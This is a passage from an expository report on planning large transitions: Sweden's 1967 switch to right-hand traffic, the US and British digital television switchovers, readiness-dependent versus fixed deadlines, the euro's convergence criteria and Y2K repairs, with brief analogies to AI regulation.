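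The average job takes 11.5 months and the longest takes 24. But B can't start until A is finished, and C can't start until B is finished, so the buses are ready after 10 + 12 + 24 = 46 months. The junctions take 8 + 18 = 26 months, the signs 20 and the teaching 8. The country therefore needs a lead time of 46 months. If it allows only 24 because no department asked for more, the bus builders will have been at work for two months when the changeover date arrives.

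The same calculation shows which tasks are worth speeding up. Finishing the junctions in half the time would not bring the date forward, because they already have 20 months to spare. Cutting the bus work from 24 months to 14 would bring it forward by ten months. A month lost on the compensation rules delays the whole change by a month, even though the paperwork looks minor beside 24 months of construction. A company loses time in the same way when the AI standard it needs to test its product against is missing.

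Parliament decided on the change in May 1963. Under the compensation rules of 10 April 1964, the state refunded necessary costs, with 5 per cent interest on the money a company had laid out (Kungl. Maj:t, 1964). From the spring of 1965 the commission reached agreements with the companies, and by 1966 it had settled the plans for about 7,000 of some 7,500 buses. Deliveries of new buses were due to run until the autumn of 1967. The commission may have needed less time than this, because people tend to fill the time they are given.

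The 1954 committee estimated that a decision in 1955 would allow a change in 1959 at the earliest. Converting the trams would take the longest. Each modern tram needed 2,910 hours of work, because the doors had to move to the other side, along with the steps, the wiring and much of the equipment under the floor. Converting Stockholm's trams in one go would have occupied all the city's tram workshops, with about 400 workers, for a year. The committee instead proposed to make the parts and prepare each tram during its regular overhaul. Trams were overhauled every 200,000 kilometres and covered 50,000 to 60,000 kilometres a year, so it would take nearly four years to overhaul them all.

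More workshops and workers could have shortened that minimum, but the committee wanted to avoid a costly rush. It also wanted to wait for a new underground line in Stockholm that would free about 200 trams and buses.

### Work that waited

Baldwin recorded a drawback of a long lead time. Once people knew that traffic would move to the right in 1967, they put off any work they would have had to redo. In Stockholm, 15 to 20 per cent of the total cost was for work that the city had delayed until the change, mainly new paving and traffic signals. Tredje lagutskottet also found that authorities across the country had avoided installing new traffic lights since the decision, which created a backlog, although growing traffic had forced them to install some complicated ones anyway.

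The 1954 committee had predicted this for public transport. It expected companies to be cautious about both scrapping and buying vehicles, and to run small old trams for longer than they otherwise would. Jönköping, which was about to replace its trams with buses, would probably have put that off until the change. A long lead time therefore also means several years with worse equipment, a drawback that no budget for the transition includes.

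The preparations also made the date harder to move. Members of Parliament proposed a delay in 1966, and one of them, Rubin, proposed in 1967 to wait until the second half of September 1969, arguing that roads would be better by then and the costs would be spread over more years. By the time of the 1966 proposals, companies had ordered about 2,000 buses that could work only in right-hand traffic. At least 1,550 of these were for city and suburban routes, where nobody could use them while traffic kept left. Those 1,550 buses were worth some 209 million kronor, at about 135,000 each, and the commission calculated that two years of interest, storage, maintenance and lost value would cost more than 55 million. It estimated the total cost of a two-year delay at 100 million or more. Parliament rejected a delay in 1966, and in February 1967 the committee recommended rejecting it again, adding that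 some of the reasons were now even stronger.

### The price of deciding late

It is less obvious that the years before 1963 were expensive too. Each time Swedish officials considered the change, they estimated what it would cost:

| Year of the proposed change | Estimated cost, million kronor |
|---|---|
| 1943 | 16 |
| 1946 | 27 |
| 1958 or 1959 | 150 |
| 1959 | 215 |
| 1967 | over 600 |

The figure of 150 million comes from a study at Sweden's academy of engineering sciences, which Kommunikationsdepartementet reproduced, and Baldwin gives the others. The figures are not directly comparable. For instance, the 1946 figure includes 2 million for transporting buses and unforeseen costs, which the earlier one left out, and prices had risen in between.

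The increase from 16 million to 600 million is more than 37-fold. Swedish consumer prices roughly tripled between 1940, when the committee made the first estimate, and 1967. Inflation alone would have raised 16 million to about 48 million, which leaves a twelvefold increase in real terms.

Traffic growth explains part of that, but the number of buses barely changed. Sweden had slightly more than 7,000 at the end of 1950 and about 7,000 before it added more to replace trams in 1967. The number of trams was falling. However, every year companies scrapped vehicles that were easy to convert and bought ones that were not. In 1930, 603 of the 844 newly registered buses held fewer than 26 people; in 1949, only 65 of 867 did. Many of the old trams could run in either direction with small changes, while their replacements had doors on only one side and needed thousands of hours of work.

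Roads account for more of the later increase than vehicles do. The academy's estimate of 150 million kronor included 130 million for buses and trams, which left about 20 million for everything else. In 1967 vehicles took slightly more than half of the 600 million, and roads, signs and signals took about 40 per cent, or 240 million. Consumer prices had risen by something like 60 per cent in the meantime, which explains little of the increase. By 1967 there were far more junctions, signals and signs to change. Some of the money also paid for improvements that the cities wanted anyway, so 600 million overstates what the switch itself required.

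The time needed for the change grew along with the cost. Andra lagutskottet (1961), another of Parliament's law committees, recalled that the experts of 1935 had urged an immediate change because a later one would cost more. They thought about a year's notice would be enough, but twenty years later the minimum was four years.

A country might still be right to wait if its income grows faster than the cost of switching. Sweden's economic forecasting institute raised this point in 1954 but could not answer it. By Baldwin's figures, the 1967 change cost about 5 per cent of one year's spending on motor transport, which the country could afford. The deaths are a stronger objection to waiting. If Roesel is right, keeping left led to nearly 300 additional deaths a year from 1953 to 1966.

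British estimates suggest that more time between the decision and the changeover lowers the cost, while putting off the decision raises it. The minister of transport told the House of Commons in July 1963 that moving British traffic to the right might cost £200 million with five years' warning, £100 million with ten and £35 million with fifteen (Hansard (1963)). The likely reason is that with fifteen years' warning, most vehicles and equipment would wear out before the date, and their owners could then buy the right kind. According to Hansard (1967), the ministry thought in April 1967 that a change with ten years' warning would cost about £350 million. That was more than three times the estimate made less than four years earlier, and there was still no decision. Both estimates were preliminary.

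## Preparing the public: the American and British television switchovers

Swedish motorists had almost nothing to buy in 1967 apart from new headlamps. Ending analogue television was harder on households. Anyone who relied on an aerial and an old set had to find out that the change affected them, choose new equipment, pay for it and get it working. The United States planned a single national switchover day and postponed it when too many people weren't ready. Britain switched region by region over five years.

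### Who would lose television

The US Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 set 17 February 2009 as the last day of full-power analogue broadcasting, replacing a rule that had tied the date to 85 per cent of households being ready. Digital broadcasts use less radio spectrum, and the government wanted to auction some of the freed frequencies and give others to the emergency services.

Most American households had little to fear. About 85 per cent subscribed to cable, satellite or telephone-company television, and those companies could convert the signal for them. *Digital Television Transition* (Goldstein, 2008), testimony for Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported a survey of 1,010 adults that spring. The survey found that 15 per cent of households watched only through an aerial and could lose all their television, and another 21 per cent had at least one set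 that would stop working. Affected households could buy a digital television, subscribe to a service or attach a converter box, which cost $40 to $70 and let an old set show the digital signal. From January 2008 every household could ask the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, for two $40 coupons towards these boxes. Each coupon expired after 90 days.

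Some 84 per cent of people in the survey had heard of the switch, but only 31 per cent could name the month and year. Of the households at risk, 45 per cent planned to do nothing or to do something that would not help. Another problem was that 30 per cent of households not at risk planned to prepare anyway, some by using coupons to buy boxes they did not need.

GAO's *Digital Television Transition* (2007) reported that the federal government had no overall plan fifteen months before the switchover. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, replied that the commission's various orders amounted to a plan.

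### The coupon money runs out

By June 2008 only 9 per cent of households had asked for coupons. In September, GAO's *Digital Television Transition* (2008) warned that demand would probably jump as the switchover date approached and that NTIA had no specific plan to handle the increase. The Commerce Department replied that it shared the concern.

Demand did jump. The law capped coupon spending at $1.34 billion, enough for 33.5 million coupons. Each coupon counted against the cap from the day NTIA sent it, and the money became available again only if the coupon expired unused. On 5 January 2009, six weeks before the planned switchover, NTIA announced that it had reached the cap. The Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* records that the waiting list grew to more than 4 million coupons for over 2 million households. At $40 each, those coupons were worth about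 $160 million. NTIA had assumed in December that people would use only about 60 per cent of coupons, so much of the money that applicants were waiting for was committed to coupons that would expire unused.

On 8 January President-elect Obama's transition team asked Congress to consider a later date. Supporters argued that a few months would let Congress pay for the missing coupons, give the FCC time to staff its call centres and let viewers fix poor reception. Opponents replied that years of advertising had taught the public one date and that a new one would confuse people. Stations would also have to pay to run two transmitters for longer, and the emergency services and mobile companies would have to wait for their frequencies.

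The outgoing commerce secretary, Carlos Gutierrez, wanted to keep the date and give NTIA another $250 million in spending authority so it could send coupons immediately. That would have covered 6.25 million coupons, more than were ever on the waiting list. But households on the list would have had about a month to receive a coupon, find a box and install it, and GAO had already found that NTIA was struggling to mail coupons within its own limit of 10 to 15 days.

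The Senate passed a delay unanimously. In the House of Representatives, a first attempt failed because it needed two thirds and the vote was 258 to 168, but a second passed on 4 February under ordinary rules. The president signed it on 11 February, six days before the old deadline. The new deadline for ending analogue broadcasting was 12 June. The law met some of the objections by letting stations switch early with the FCC's consent and letting the emergency services use any frequencies that became vacant. The coupon money came in a separate economic stimulus act, which the president signed on 17 February, the original deadline. NTIA cleared the waiting list on 21 March.

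### How fast households got ready

The audience research company Nielsen regularly estimated the share of homes that were "completely unready", meaning that none of their sets would work after the switch. This share fell from 9.6 per cent in June 2008 to 4.4 per cent in mid-February 2009 and 2.5 per cent on 7 June. Nielsen's *800,000 Homes Have Upgraded to DTV Since June 12 Transition* (2009) continues the series to the end of June. The table converts the series into monthly rates, treating the June 2008 figure as mid-month.

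| Period | Completely unready, start to end | Fall per month, in percentage points | Share of the remaining unready homes that got ready each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 to 15 February 2009 | 9.6% to 4.4% | 0.65 | 9% |
| of which 21 December to 15 February | 6.8% to 4.4% | 1.30 | 21% |
| 15 February to 7 June 2009 (the delay) | 4.4% to 2.5% | 0.52 | 14% |
| 7 to 28 June 2009 (the switch) | 2.5% to 1.5% | 1.45 | 52% |

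Progress in percentage points was slower after the postponement than before it, but this slightly understates the pace during the delay because far fewer homes were left to convert. As a share of the homes still unready, progress during the delay was faster than the average of the previous eight months, though slower than in the weeks before the old date. Progress was by far the fastest when the signals stopped. About two fifths of the unready homes got ready in the three weeks around the switch, nearly as large a share as in the sixteen weeks of the delay.

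The number of unready households fell by about 2.2 million during the delay, from about 5 million on 15 February to 2.8 million. On 12 June NTIA credited the delay and the stimulus money with a larger fall, from 6.5 million to 2.8 million, but the 6.5 million was a January estimate.

Even that smaller figure doesn't measure what the delay achieved, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. If the signals had stopped in February, many of the 2.2 million would probably have rushed to the shops, as others did in June. They would have been without television for days or weeks, and some would have had no coupon. Hundreds of stations also switched over on 17 February despite the delay, which must have prompted some of the later conversions. The most likely benefit of the delay is that a couple of million households got ready while their sets still worked. The drawback is that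 almost a thousand stations kept their analogue transmitters running for four more months.

### Rehearsals

On 8 September 2008, five months before the original date, the FCC had tested the switch in Wilmington, North Carolina, where most stations stopped broadcasting in analogue. About 14,000 of the area's 180,000 households relied on aerials. In the first five days 1,828 people called the FCC's help line, and only 5 per cent of them had not known about the switch. Of the callers, 18 per cent had trouble with a converter box and 23 per cent with an aerial or poor reception. Another 30 per cent lived outside the area and had lost a station whose digital signal did not reach as far as its analogue one.

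Reception was a problem because a weak analogue signal gives a fuzzy picture, whereas a weak digital one gives none. A household could know the date, own the right box and still have a blank screen. After Wilmington, the FCC and NTIA urged people to connect their boxes early and test them. Stations briefly cut their analogue programmes to show viewers what would happen, much as ARPANET's operators had done in 1982. From March 2009 the FCC also required stations that expected to lose 2 per cent or more of their analogue viewers to warn the public.

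The Wilmington stations had left a notice on their old channels about where to get help. This would have been illegal after the national date, so Congress changed the law in December 2008. In June 2009, 118 stations in 85 areas kept an analogue "nightlight" on air for up to 30 days, with emergency information and advice on the switch.

The postponement accidentally produced a larger rehearsal. About 790 of some 1,760 full-power stations ended their analogue signals before 12 June, hundreds of them on 17 February. Where all four big networks' stations in an area wanted to stop, the FCC required at least one to keep broadcasting local news and emergency information in analogue. The rehearsal was gentler than the final switchover because viewers lost only some channels and most of the early stations were in smaller markets.

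The help line took more than 900,000 calls between 8 and 15 June. Of the calls on 14 June, 28 per cent were about setting up a box, 26 per cent about one missing station and 23 per cent about reception in general. Most of these callers had already taken steps to prepare. The Nielsen series doesn't measure their difficulties, because it counted a home as ready once it had the equipment.

### Who was least ready

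Older households were the best prepared, even though they relied on aerials more often than younger ones and officials had worried about them in particular. On 7 June, 1.3 per cent of homes in Nielsen's over-55 group were completely unready, compared with 4.6 per cent in the under-35 group. The campaigns aimed at older people may have worked, or older people may have cared more about television.

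By June, 5.1 per cent of Black households were unready, compared with 4.3 per cent of Hispanic, 3.1 per cent of Asian and 1.9 per cent of white households. Every group had improved during the delay, but Black households went from being about twice as likely as white ones to be unready in mid-February to nearly three times as likely by June. Poorer people relied more on aerials and knew less about the switch. In GAO's survey, 19 per cent of households with incomes below $50,000 depended entirely on aerials, against 7 per cent of those above $100,000. Only 69 per cent of people with incomes below $15,000 had heard of the switch. Readiness also varied by city. Around the time the coupon money ran out, Nielsen found 12.4 per cent of homes unready in Albuquerque and 1.8 per cent in Hartford and New Haven, according to Daily Research News Online.

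The FCC and NTIA had concentrated their publicity on 45 high-risk areas, but as of June 2008 households there had requested coupons no more often than households elsewhere. Households in mostly Hispanic areas had requested more than twice as many as those in other areas, but people in both mostly Hispanic and mostly Black areas were much less likely to use the coupons they received. NTIA refused coupons to nursing home residents until October 2008 because they had no postal address of their own. Help in the home came late, but by June 2009 the FCC had hired contractors who could install 200,000 boxes for free.

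### Britain, one region at a time

British broadcasters' licences required them to follow the 2005 regional timetable, whether or not viewers were ready. Digital UK, a non-profit company that the broadcasters set up at the government's request, ran the programme.

Engineering was a major reason for switching in stages. According to *Preparations for Digital Switchover* (2008), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, engineers had to convert 1,154 transmitter sites. A single national date would have meant waiting until the last site was finished, in 2012. The regions also had to switch in an order that kept new digital signals from interfering with analogue ones in neighbouring regions and countries. Staging also let crews move equipment from one region to the next and let staff give proper help to people who would struggle, according to Hocking and Aldous's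 *The Journey to Digital Switchover* (2012), which reports a talk by one of Digital UK's regional managers.

Whitehaven and the surrounding district of Copeland, in north-west England, switched first, with about 25,000 households. The Border region followed from November 2008, then the south-west of England, Wales and, in late 2009, the region around Manchester. London, the north-east of England and Northern Ireland came last, in 2012. According to *The UK's switch to digital TV* (Pumfrey, 2017), written by the programme's director, only about 7 million homes had switched by the end of 2010, and nearly 20 million followed in the next two years.

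Whitehaven lost its analogue channels in two steps, BBC2 on 17 October 2007 and the others four weeks later. Awareness of the switchover there had reached 95 per cent about a year earlier and 100 per cent a few days before the first step. Yet just before that step, up to a fifth of households had no digital box, according to Advanced Television's *Bumpy start for digital TV switchover* (2007). By the time the remaining channels were switched off, more than 99 per cent of households had converted at least one set.

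Nobody with an old set could miss the warning when BBC2 disappeared, and they lost only that channel for four weeks. Pumfrey calls this kind of event a "moment of compulsion" and observes that everyone waits until the last minute. Digital UK timed its publicity accordingly, trying to make people aware a year ahead, explaining what to do at six months, encouraging them to get ready at one month and pressing the stragglers in the last week. American viewers had no similar early loss of a single channel, except where a station happened to switch early.

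People can also be ready for a change without understanding it. In late 2007, 85 per cent of British households already had digital television on their main set, but 31 per cent of people did not know that they would need digital equipment after the switch. Many households had bought a box for the extra channels. Shops were still selling analogue sets, which made up 1.8 million, or 45 per cent, of the televisions sold in the first seven months of 2007. That November, about half the staff in shops displaying the official "digital tick" label could not explain it properly. If Digital UK had tracked only awareness, which stood at 89 per cent, it would have missed both the people who were ready without knowing it and those still buying analogue sets.

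### The Help Scheme

Anyone in the United States could request a coupon, but they had to buy and install the converter box themselves. Britain offered no general subsidy, but it helped people aged 75 or over, people on certain disability benefits and people registered as blind or partially sighted. The BBC ran the Help Scheme with £603 million from the television licence fee. The scheme supplied and fitted an easy-to-use box, replaced the aerial if necessary and taught people how to use the equipment. Those on low-income benefits paid nothing, and others paid £40.

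The government expected 4.7 million of the 7 million eligible households to apply, a forecast that drew on a trial in 400 homes. By November 2007, the scheme had equipped just over 2,000 of the roughly 9,500 eligible homes in Copeland, according to Digital TV News' *UK's first TV switchover completed*.

People disagreed about why so few had applied. Government officials doubted that the £40 charge was to blame, because only 2 per cent of those who explained their refusal mentioned cost. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee pointed out in its *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Eighth Report* that only 1,840 people had given any reason, fewer than a fifth of the eligible homes. The BBC's research found that many people thought the scheme an expensive way to go digital, understandably, since a basic box cost about £20. Others no longer needed help. Nationally, 55 per cent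 of people aged 75 and over already had digital television, against a forecast of 42 per cent.

When the National Audit Office put Copeland's take-up into the government's cost model, the scheme's estimated cost fell from £603 million to about £350 million. The Office called this estimate illustrative because Copeland was small and had unusually many satellite dishes. The final cost was £340 million. The scheme helped 1.3 million people, and 94 per cent were satisfied, according to the UK government's *On time and under budget, an all-digital UK* (2012). The cost per person was about £260, roughly double the cost per household implied by the original forecast, probably because many overheads did not depend on how many people applied.

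Low take-up was not necessarily a failure. The Consumer Expert Group's *Supporting Vulnerable Consumers with Targeted Assistance Before, During and After Digital Radio* (2013), which charities and consumer bodies wrote to advise on a possible radio switchover, reports that fewer than a fifth of those eligible applied and that family and friends helped many of the rest. For those who did apply, the help was often essential. The group opposed giving such people vouchers instead, arguing that they might buy equipment they could not use and that helpline staff would have to know every model on the market. The unused American coupons are consistent with this argument but don't prove it, since people leave vouchers unused for many reasons.

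### What later regions gained

Digital UK's review of Whitehaven, as summarised in DVB's *Report on Whitehaven ASO published*, called for better communication between landlords and tenants, a clearer explanation of the Help Scheme and a shorter gap between the two steps of the switchover. By September 2012, the gap in north-east England was two weeks. The Help Scheme also expanded to cover people who had lived in a care home for six months or more. A few weeks before the switchover ended, about 12 per cent of viewers in the last region had asked for help.

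Switching the whole country on one day offers no such chance to correct mistakes. The US government learned from Wilmington that reception mattered more than awareness, and acted on it. But it had only one small trial and five months, and the trial could not show how coupon demand would change across the country in the last weeks. Britain knew from the first 25,000 households that its help budget was probably too large, and had four years to check.

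A staged rollout helps only if there is time to apply the lessons of each stage. The BBC invited bids for the national Help Scheme contract in November 2007, the month Copeland completed its switchover, before Copeland could be fully evaluated. The National Audit Office suggested a separate contract for the Border region to allow more time, but the government thought it had already learned most of the operational lessons and that a separate contract would be poor value.

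Stages can also delay one another. Bad weather in 2007 delayed work at Winter Hill, the mast that served 3 million households around Manchester, and moving engineers there to catch up could have held up other regions. Britain could switch in stages only because viewers in Whitehaven, unlike Swedish drivers, could change years before the rest of the country without harming anyone.

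## Fixed dates and dates that depend on readiness

The British and US governments first planned to end analogue television once enough households could receive digital signals, but both eventually ended it on dates that did not depend on readiness. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2002) reports that the British threshold was at least 95 per cent of households. The US Congress had set a similar test at 85 per cent.

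Both governments had therefore chosen conditional dates, whose advantage is that nobody has to follow a rule before it is possible to do so. Legislators choose dates years ahead, when they cannot know how quickly factories will make a new device or engineers will finish a standard. If the work runs late, a conditional date moves automatically, but with a fixed date, either people are cut off or legislators have to pass a hurried postponement, as Congress did in February 2009. The European Commission gave a similar reason in 2025 when it proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties until standards were available.

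The drawback is that a conditional date can give companies less reason to prepare. Suppose a rule will cost each of ten companies €1 million a month once it applies, and getting ready takes a year and costs €3 million. If the rule starts on a fixed date three years away, and a company that isn't ready must stop selling, all ten will prepare in time because waiting doesn't move the date. If the rule instead starts only when eight of the ten are ready, any three can delay it by not preparing, which saves each of them €12 million a year. Even a company that doesn't object to the rule has a reason to wait, since it could spend €3 million preparing for a rule that never starts.

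Legislators can limit stalling with a backstop date. Suppose the rule starts after three years even if the companies have not passed the test. The companies could have been ready after one year, so stalling saves each of them at most two years of costs, or €24 million. They have to start preparing by the end of the second year. If most of them prefer delay, the rule will probably start on the backstop date and the test will have made little difference.

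### The 85 per cent rule

The US government had lent each full-power television station a second channel, free of charge, so that it could broadcast in digital alongside its analogue service. In 1997 Congress ordered the stations to end their analogue broadcasts by 31 December 2006 and hand back the spare frequencies. But the FCC had to give a station more time, if it asked, when any of these was true in its local market:

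- a station affiliated with one of the four biggest networks was not yet broadcasting in digital
- converter boxes for old sets were not generally available
- 15 per cent or more of households could not receive digital television

The third exception, which became known as the 85 per cent rule, set no final deadline. GAO wrote in 2005 that analogue licences would end in December 2006 or when 85 per cent of households were ready, "whichever is later".

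A household counted as ready if it had a digital set or a converter box, or if it subscribed to a cable or satellite service that carried a digital channel from every digital broadcaster in the market. If a service left out even one station, its subscribers who had no digital equipment of their own did not count. TV Technology's *Looking Out for Number Two* points out that carrying every station was not easy, because fifteen markets had more than 19 stations each, some of them over 55 miles from the centre.

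Five years after the law passed, the FCC had not decided what a "market" was, how to measure readiness, or whether to count a cable household that could not display the digital channels. Its officials told GAO that this was not urgent because so few people had digital sets, but the answers could decide the date. A hypothetical market of 100 households shows how. Seventy have cable, 17 have satellite and 13 have only an aerial. Ten households own digital sets, and eight of those have cable. Only the cable company carries every station in digital. If the FCC counts all 70 cable homes, plus the two other homes with digital sets, 72 per cent of the market is ready, but if it counts only homes that can display the signal, the figure is 10 per cent.

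In 2004 Kenneth Ferree, head of the FCC's Media Bureau, proposed a way to reach the 85 per cent threshold almost everywhere on 1 January 2009. From that date cable companies would have to make each local station's digital signal viewable by all their subscribers, converting it for old sets if necessary, so all cable homes, nearly 70 per cent of the country's homes, would count. The FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, told senators that many broadcasters wanted to count every television set in every home instead, which would have extended the transition by decades, according to TV Technology's *FCC's Powell wants hard DTV transition by 2009*. FCC staff later estimated that the last analogue sets would wear out in 2032.

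### Who gained from waiting

The broadcasters' trade association had campaigned for the 15 per cent clause in 1997. *Broadcasters Agree to Hard Date DTV Transition* (Mark, 2005) reports Powell's forecast that the clause would delay the transition by at least a decade. Michael Calabrese of the New America Foundation, a think tank, testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that some insiders thought the transition would not end before 2025 (*Completing the Digital Television Transition*, 2004). Both men were arguing for a firm date, and Congress changed the rule before anyone could check their forecasts. But most of the industry experts GAO interviewed in 2001 and 2002 also expected most markets to miss the 2006 target.

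Commercial stations had good reason not to hurry. They kept both channels until the test was met. After that, they risked losing the 15 per cent or so of viewers who relied on an aerial and an analogue set, as the Los Angeles Times' *Powell Won't Seek Vote on Digital TV Plan* (2005) explains. They also had some influence over whether the test was met, since they negotiated with cable companies over carrying their digital channels.

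Delay was expensive too, because stations had to run two transmitters. In 2004 the trade body for public television asked its members when they could stop analogue broadcasting. 81 per cent said they could stop by the end of 2007 if they had guaranteed cable carriage, cheap converter boxes and a new fund for digital programmes. Without these, 86 per cent said 2010 or much later. The trade body was lobbying for the fund, so the first figure may be optimistic. Still, the survey suggests that many public stations did not want the delay and were waiting for viewers to be ready.

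Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the FCC, told the Senate Commerce Committee that broadcasters "actively seek to sabotage" the transition to digital television, and blamed their incentives, not bad character. He compared them with mobile phone companies, which had moved from analogue to digital without a government deadline, spending billions and giving customers free digital handsets. Digital calls took up less of the airwaves, and the phone companies could use the capacity they freed, while a television station that finished early had to give its freed channel back.

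Firms that had nothing against the transition also held back. Electronics makers had little reason to produce converter boxes, because most homes had cable or satellite and nobody knew when old sets would stop working. KCSM, a public station in San Mateo, California, ended its analogue service early, in May 2004, because it was losing the lease on its tower. It had warned viewers and contacted local shops, but a retailer soon begged the station to stop sending customers because there was nothing to sell them. KCSM lost 38 per cent of its audience. The law's second exception protected viewers elsewhere from the same experience, but it also made the shortage of boxes a reason to extend the date.

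Emergency services were also waiting for their assigned frequencies, which about 75 of the country's 1,500 stations were still using. Representative Jane Harman told the senators that police and fire departments could not start investing in new radios without a definite date.

### Congress removes the test

Budget pressure helped persuade Congress to set a firm date. In 2005 Republican leaders told the commerce committee in each house to find $4.8 billion to reduce the deficit. An auction of the analogue frequencies might bring in as much as $30 billion, and bidders would pay more if they knew when they could start using them. That July the broadcasters' association accepted that Congress would require analogue broadcasts to end on a fixed date in 2009.

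The House of Representatives wanted a deadline of 31 December 2008, and the Senate wanted 7 April 2009 (Kruger and Moore, *The Digital TV Transition*, 2006). They settled on 17 February 2009. In a few lines under the heading "Firm Deadline", the US Congress's *Deficit Reduction Act of 2005* (2006) replaces the old date with the new one and deletes the paragraph that contained the three exceptions.

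Shops were selling converter boxes by early 2008. The firm date was not the only reason, because the same law funded the $40 coupons, which guaranteed makers a market. But Congress would have found it hard to design a coupon programme without knowing when people would need the boxes.

The 85 per cent rule had another weakness. Even if every market had met it, the law would have allowed the FCC to cut off up to 15 per cent of American households, or nearly 16 million. Calabrese thought that no politician would let this happen, and called the obstacle "the last granny rule". GAO pointed to a precedent in which courts ordered a satellite company to stop supplying certain channels to about 2 million subscribers. So many of them wrote to Congress that it came under considerable pressure to find a solution before the signals went off. Congress postponed the switch in February 2009 even though far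 fewer than 15 per cent of homes were completely unready. The 85 per cent threshold was too high to meet on time, and meeting it would still have left too many households unready for the switch to be acceptable.

### How the euro got its date

European governments designed a conditional date with a backstop when they agreed at Maastricht in December 1991 to create a single currency. They wanted the participating economies to be similar enough to share one. The Bank of England's *The Maastricht agreement on economic and monetary union*, published two months later, lists the tests for each country:

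- inflation no more than 1.5 percentage points above that of, at most, the three countries with the lowest inflation
- a government deficit of no more than 3 per cent of GDP and debt of no more than 60 per cent, with some exceptions
- at least two years within the normal limits of the Exchange Rate Mechanism, which restricted movements between European currencies, without devaluing
- long-term interest rates no more than 2 points above those of the same low-inflation countries

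Article 109j of the treaty, reproduced by the Luxembourg research centre CVCE in *Article from the Treaty on European Union relating to the convergence criteria* (2012), sets out the procedure. The Commission and the European Monetary Institute, the forerunner of the European Central Bank, would report on each country's progress. By 31 December 1996, heads of government would vote on whether a majority of countries met the conditions and whether it was appropriate to go ahead. If so, they would set a date. If they set no date, the next paragraph provided that monetary union, which the treaty called the "third stage", "shall start on 1 January 1999".

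An early start needed a qualified majority, in which larger countries had more votes. Among the twelve members of 1992, this meant 54 of 76 votes, so any group with 23 could block it. Two of the four largest countries and Denmark would have been enough. The 1999 start needed no vote, and governments could have stopped it only through a treaty change ratified by every member.

In December 1996 the heads of government concluded that most countries did not meet the conditions, and set no date. They did not set one in 1997 either, so the backstop became the actual date.

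Until the end of 1997, Article 109j allowed the governments to bring the date forward if a majority of countries qualified. After that, they still had to decide before 1 July 1998 which countries qualified, but the date no longer depended on a majority. In May 1998 they admitted eleven of the fifteen members. Britain and Denmark had negotiated the right to stay out, and Greece and Sweden did not qualify.

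This gave countries that were behind a different incentive from the one American television markets had. A local market where too few households were ready could keep its analogue signals, but if a country failed the Maastricht tests, the others would start without it. Governments that wanted to join therefore tried to pass, sometimes by doubtful means. France brought its 1997 deficit down to about 3 per cent with the help of a one-off payment from France Télécom, which in return passed its pension obligations to the state. The governments also admitted Belgium and Italy, whose debts were around 120 per cent of GDP, because the treaty allowed debt above 60 per cent if it was falling towards that level fast enough. With the date fixed, governments had more reason to interpret the criteria loosely. The Bank of England had predicted in 1992 that the criteria probably could not be applied "purely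 mechanically".

Few fixed-date transitions can leave unprepared participants behind in this way, and a switch to driving on the other side of the road cannot do so at all.

### What a readiness test needs

Whoever controls the readiness test also controls the date, so the judge should be someone who neither gains nor loses from delay. The FCC came fairly close to being such a judge, but it had no agreed way of counting when it had to decide whether the test was met. In Europe, the Commission and the Monetary Institute wrote the reports, but the final decision belonged to the governments whose own economies were being assessed.

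The readiness measure should be something that the regulated parties cannot keep low. The share of households able to receive every local station was a poor choice, because it depended on agreements between stations and cable companies. The availability of affordable converter boxes in shops would have been a better measure, because broadcasters did not make the boxes. But the box makers were waiting for a date, so a test based on their output could have gone unmet for years without anyone trying to obstruct it.

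A backstop solves that problem if people can be ready by then. Governments can also directly help people who aren't ready. Berlin's regulator announced its switch to digital television in February 2002 and completed it in August 2003, and the authorities bought converter boxes for 6,000 low-income households. This was cheap because only about 7 per cent of homes there relied mainly on an aerial.

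Japan estimated readiness and then fixed the date. Officials told GAO that they had considered how long a Japanese television set lasted, eight years on average, and what digital sets would cost once they were mass-produced. They concluded that analogue broadcasting could end in 2011 without serious harm to viewers. It ended that July, except in three prefectures hit by the March earthquake, which had until March 2012.

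## Industry readiness: measuring it, testing it and supplying what firms depend on

Japanese officials could choose a date for ending analogue television by estimating how long a set lasts. It is harder to judge whether companies and public agencies will be ready for a date, because outsiders can't see most of the work. Firms may also depend on something only others can supply, such as a certificate. US agencies repaired their computers in time for the year 2000, and in 2024 the US securities industry began settling trades a day sooner on the date its regulator had set. In both cases readiness looked poor until quite late. In Europe, by contrast, too few organisations could issue the certificates that medical device makers needed.

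### From 21 per cent to 99.9 per cent

In May 1997, 21 per cent of the critical computer systems in the 24 major US departments and agencies could handle dates after 1999. By December 1999 the figure was 99.9 per cent, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). The agencies reported their progress to the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

Before the year 2000 work, no federal agency had a complete list of its own computer systems. Each agency had to make one, decide which systems were critical, repair or replace those, test them and put them back into service. In January 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, still had an incomplete list, no overall strategy and no schedule.

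Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains that the thorough repair was to store every year with four digits, which meant changing all the programs and files that exchanged dates. The quicker repair, called windowing, kept two-digit years and added a rule for reading them. For example, a program might treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheaper, but it worked only if connected systems used the same rule, and it fails once dates pass the end of the window.

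OMB required agencies to report quarterly from 15 May 1997. That year it judged that only eight of the 24 agencies were making sufficient progress, and in 1998 it made the other 16 report monthly. A House of Representatives subcommittee gave agencies grades, which the Department of Energy said got the attention of its senior managers. Congressional committees held more than 100 hearings on the problem within four years, and in October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money. Agencies could also rehire retired staff without the usual cut in pay.

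An early internal deadline is useful partly because people who miss it still have time to finish. The 1 January 2000 deadline was fixed, so early in 1998 OMB brought forward its own target for having repaired systems in use, from November 1999 to March 1999. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the new target, but the other 11 had nine months left.

The percentages came from agencies' own reports on systems they had classed as critical themselves, so outside checks mattered. Auditors at the Department of Defense wrote more than 200 reports on its progress. Outside reviewers found problems at contractors that processed claims for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans.

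Testing systems one at a time could miss faults in the connections between them. The Department of Defense therefore traced the path information took through its systems during each main mission, and tested the systems on that path together. It ran 31 major end-to-end tests and 56 large tests of connected systems. The housing department ranked its connections by risk and tested the riskiest with current and future dates.

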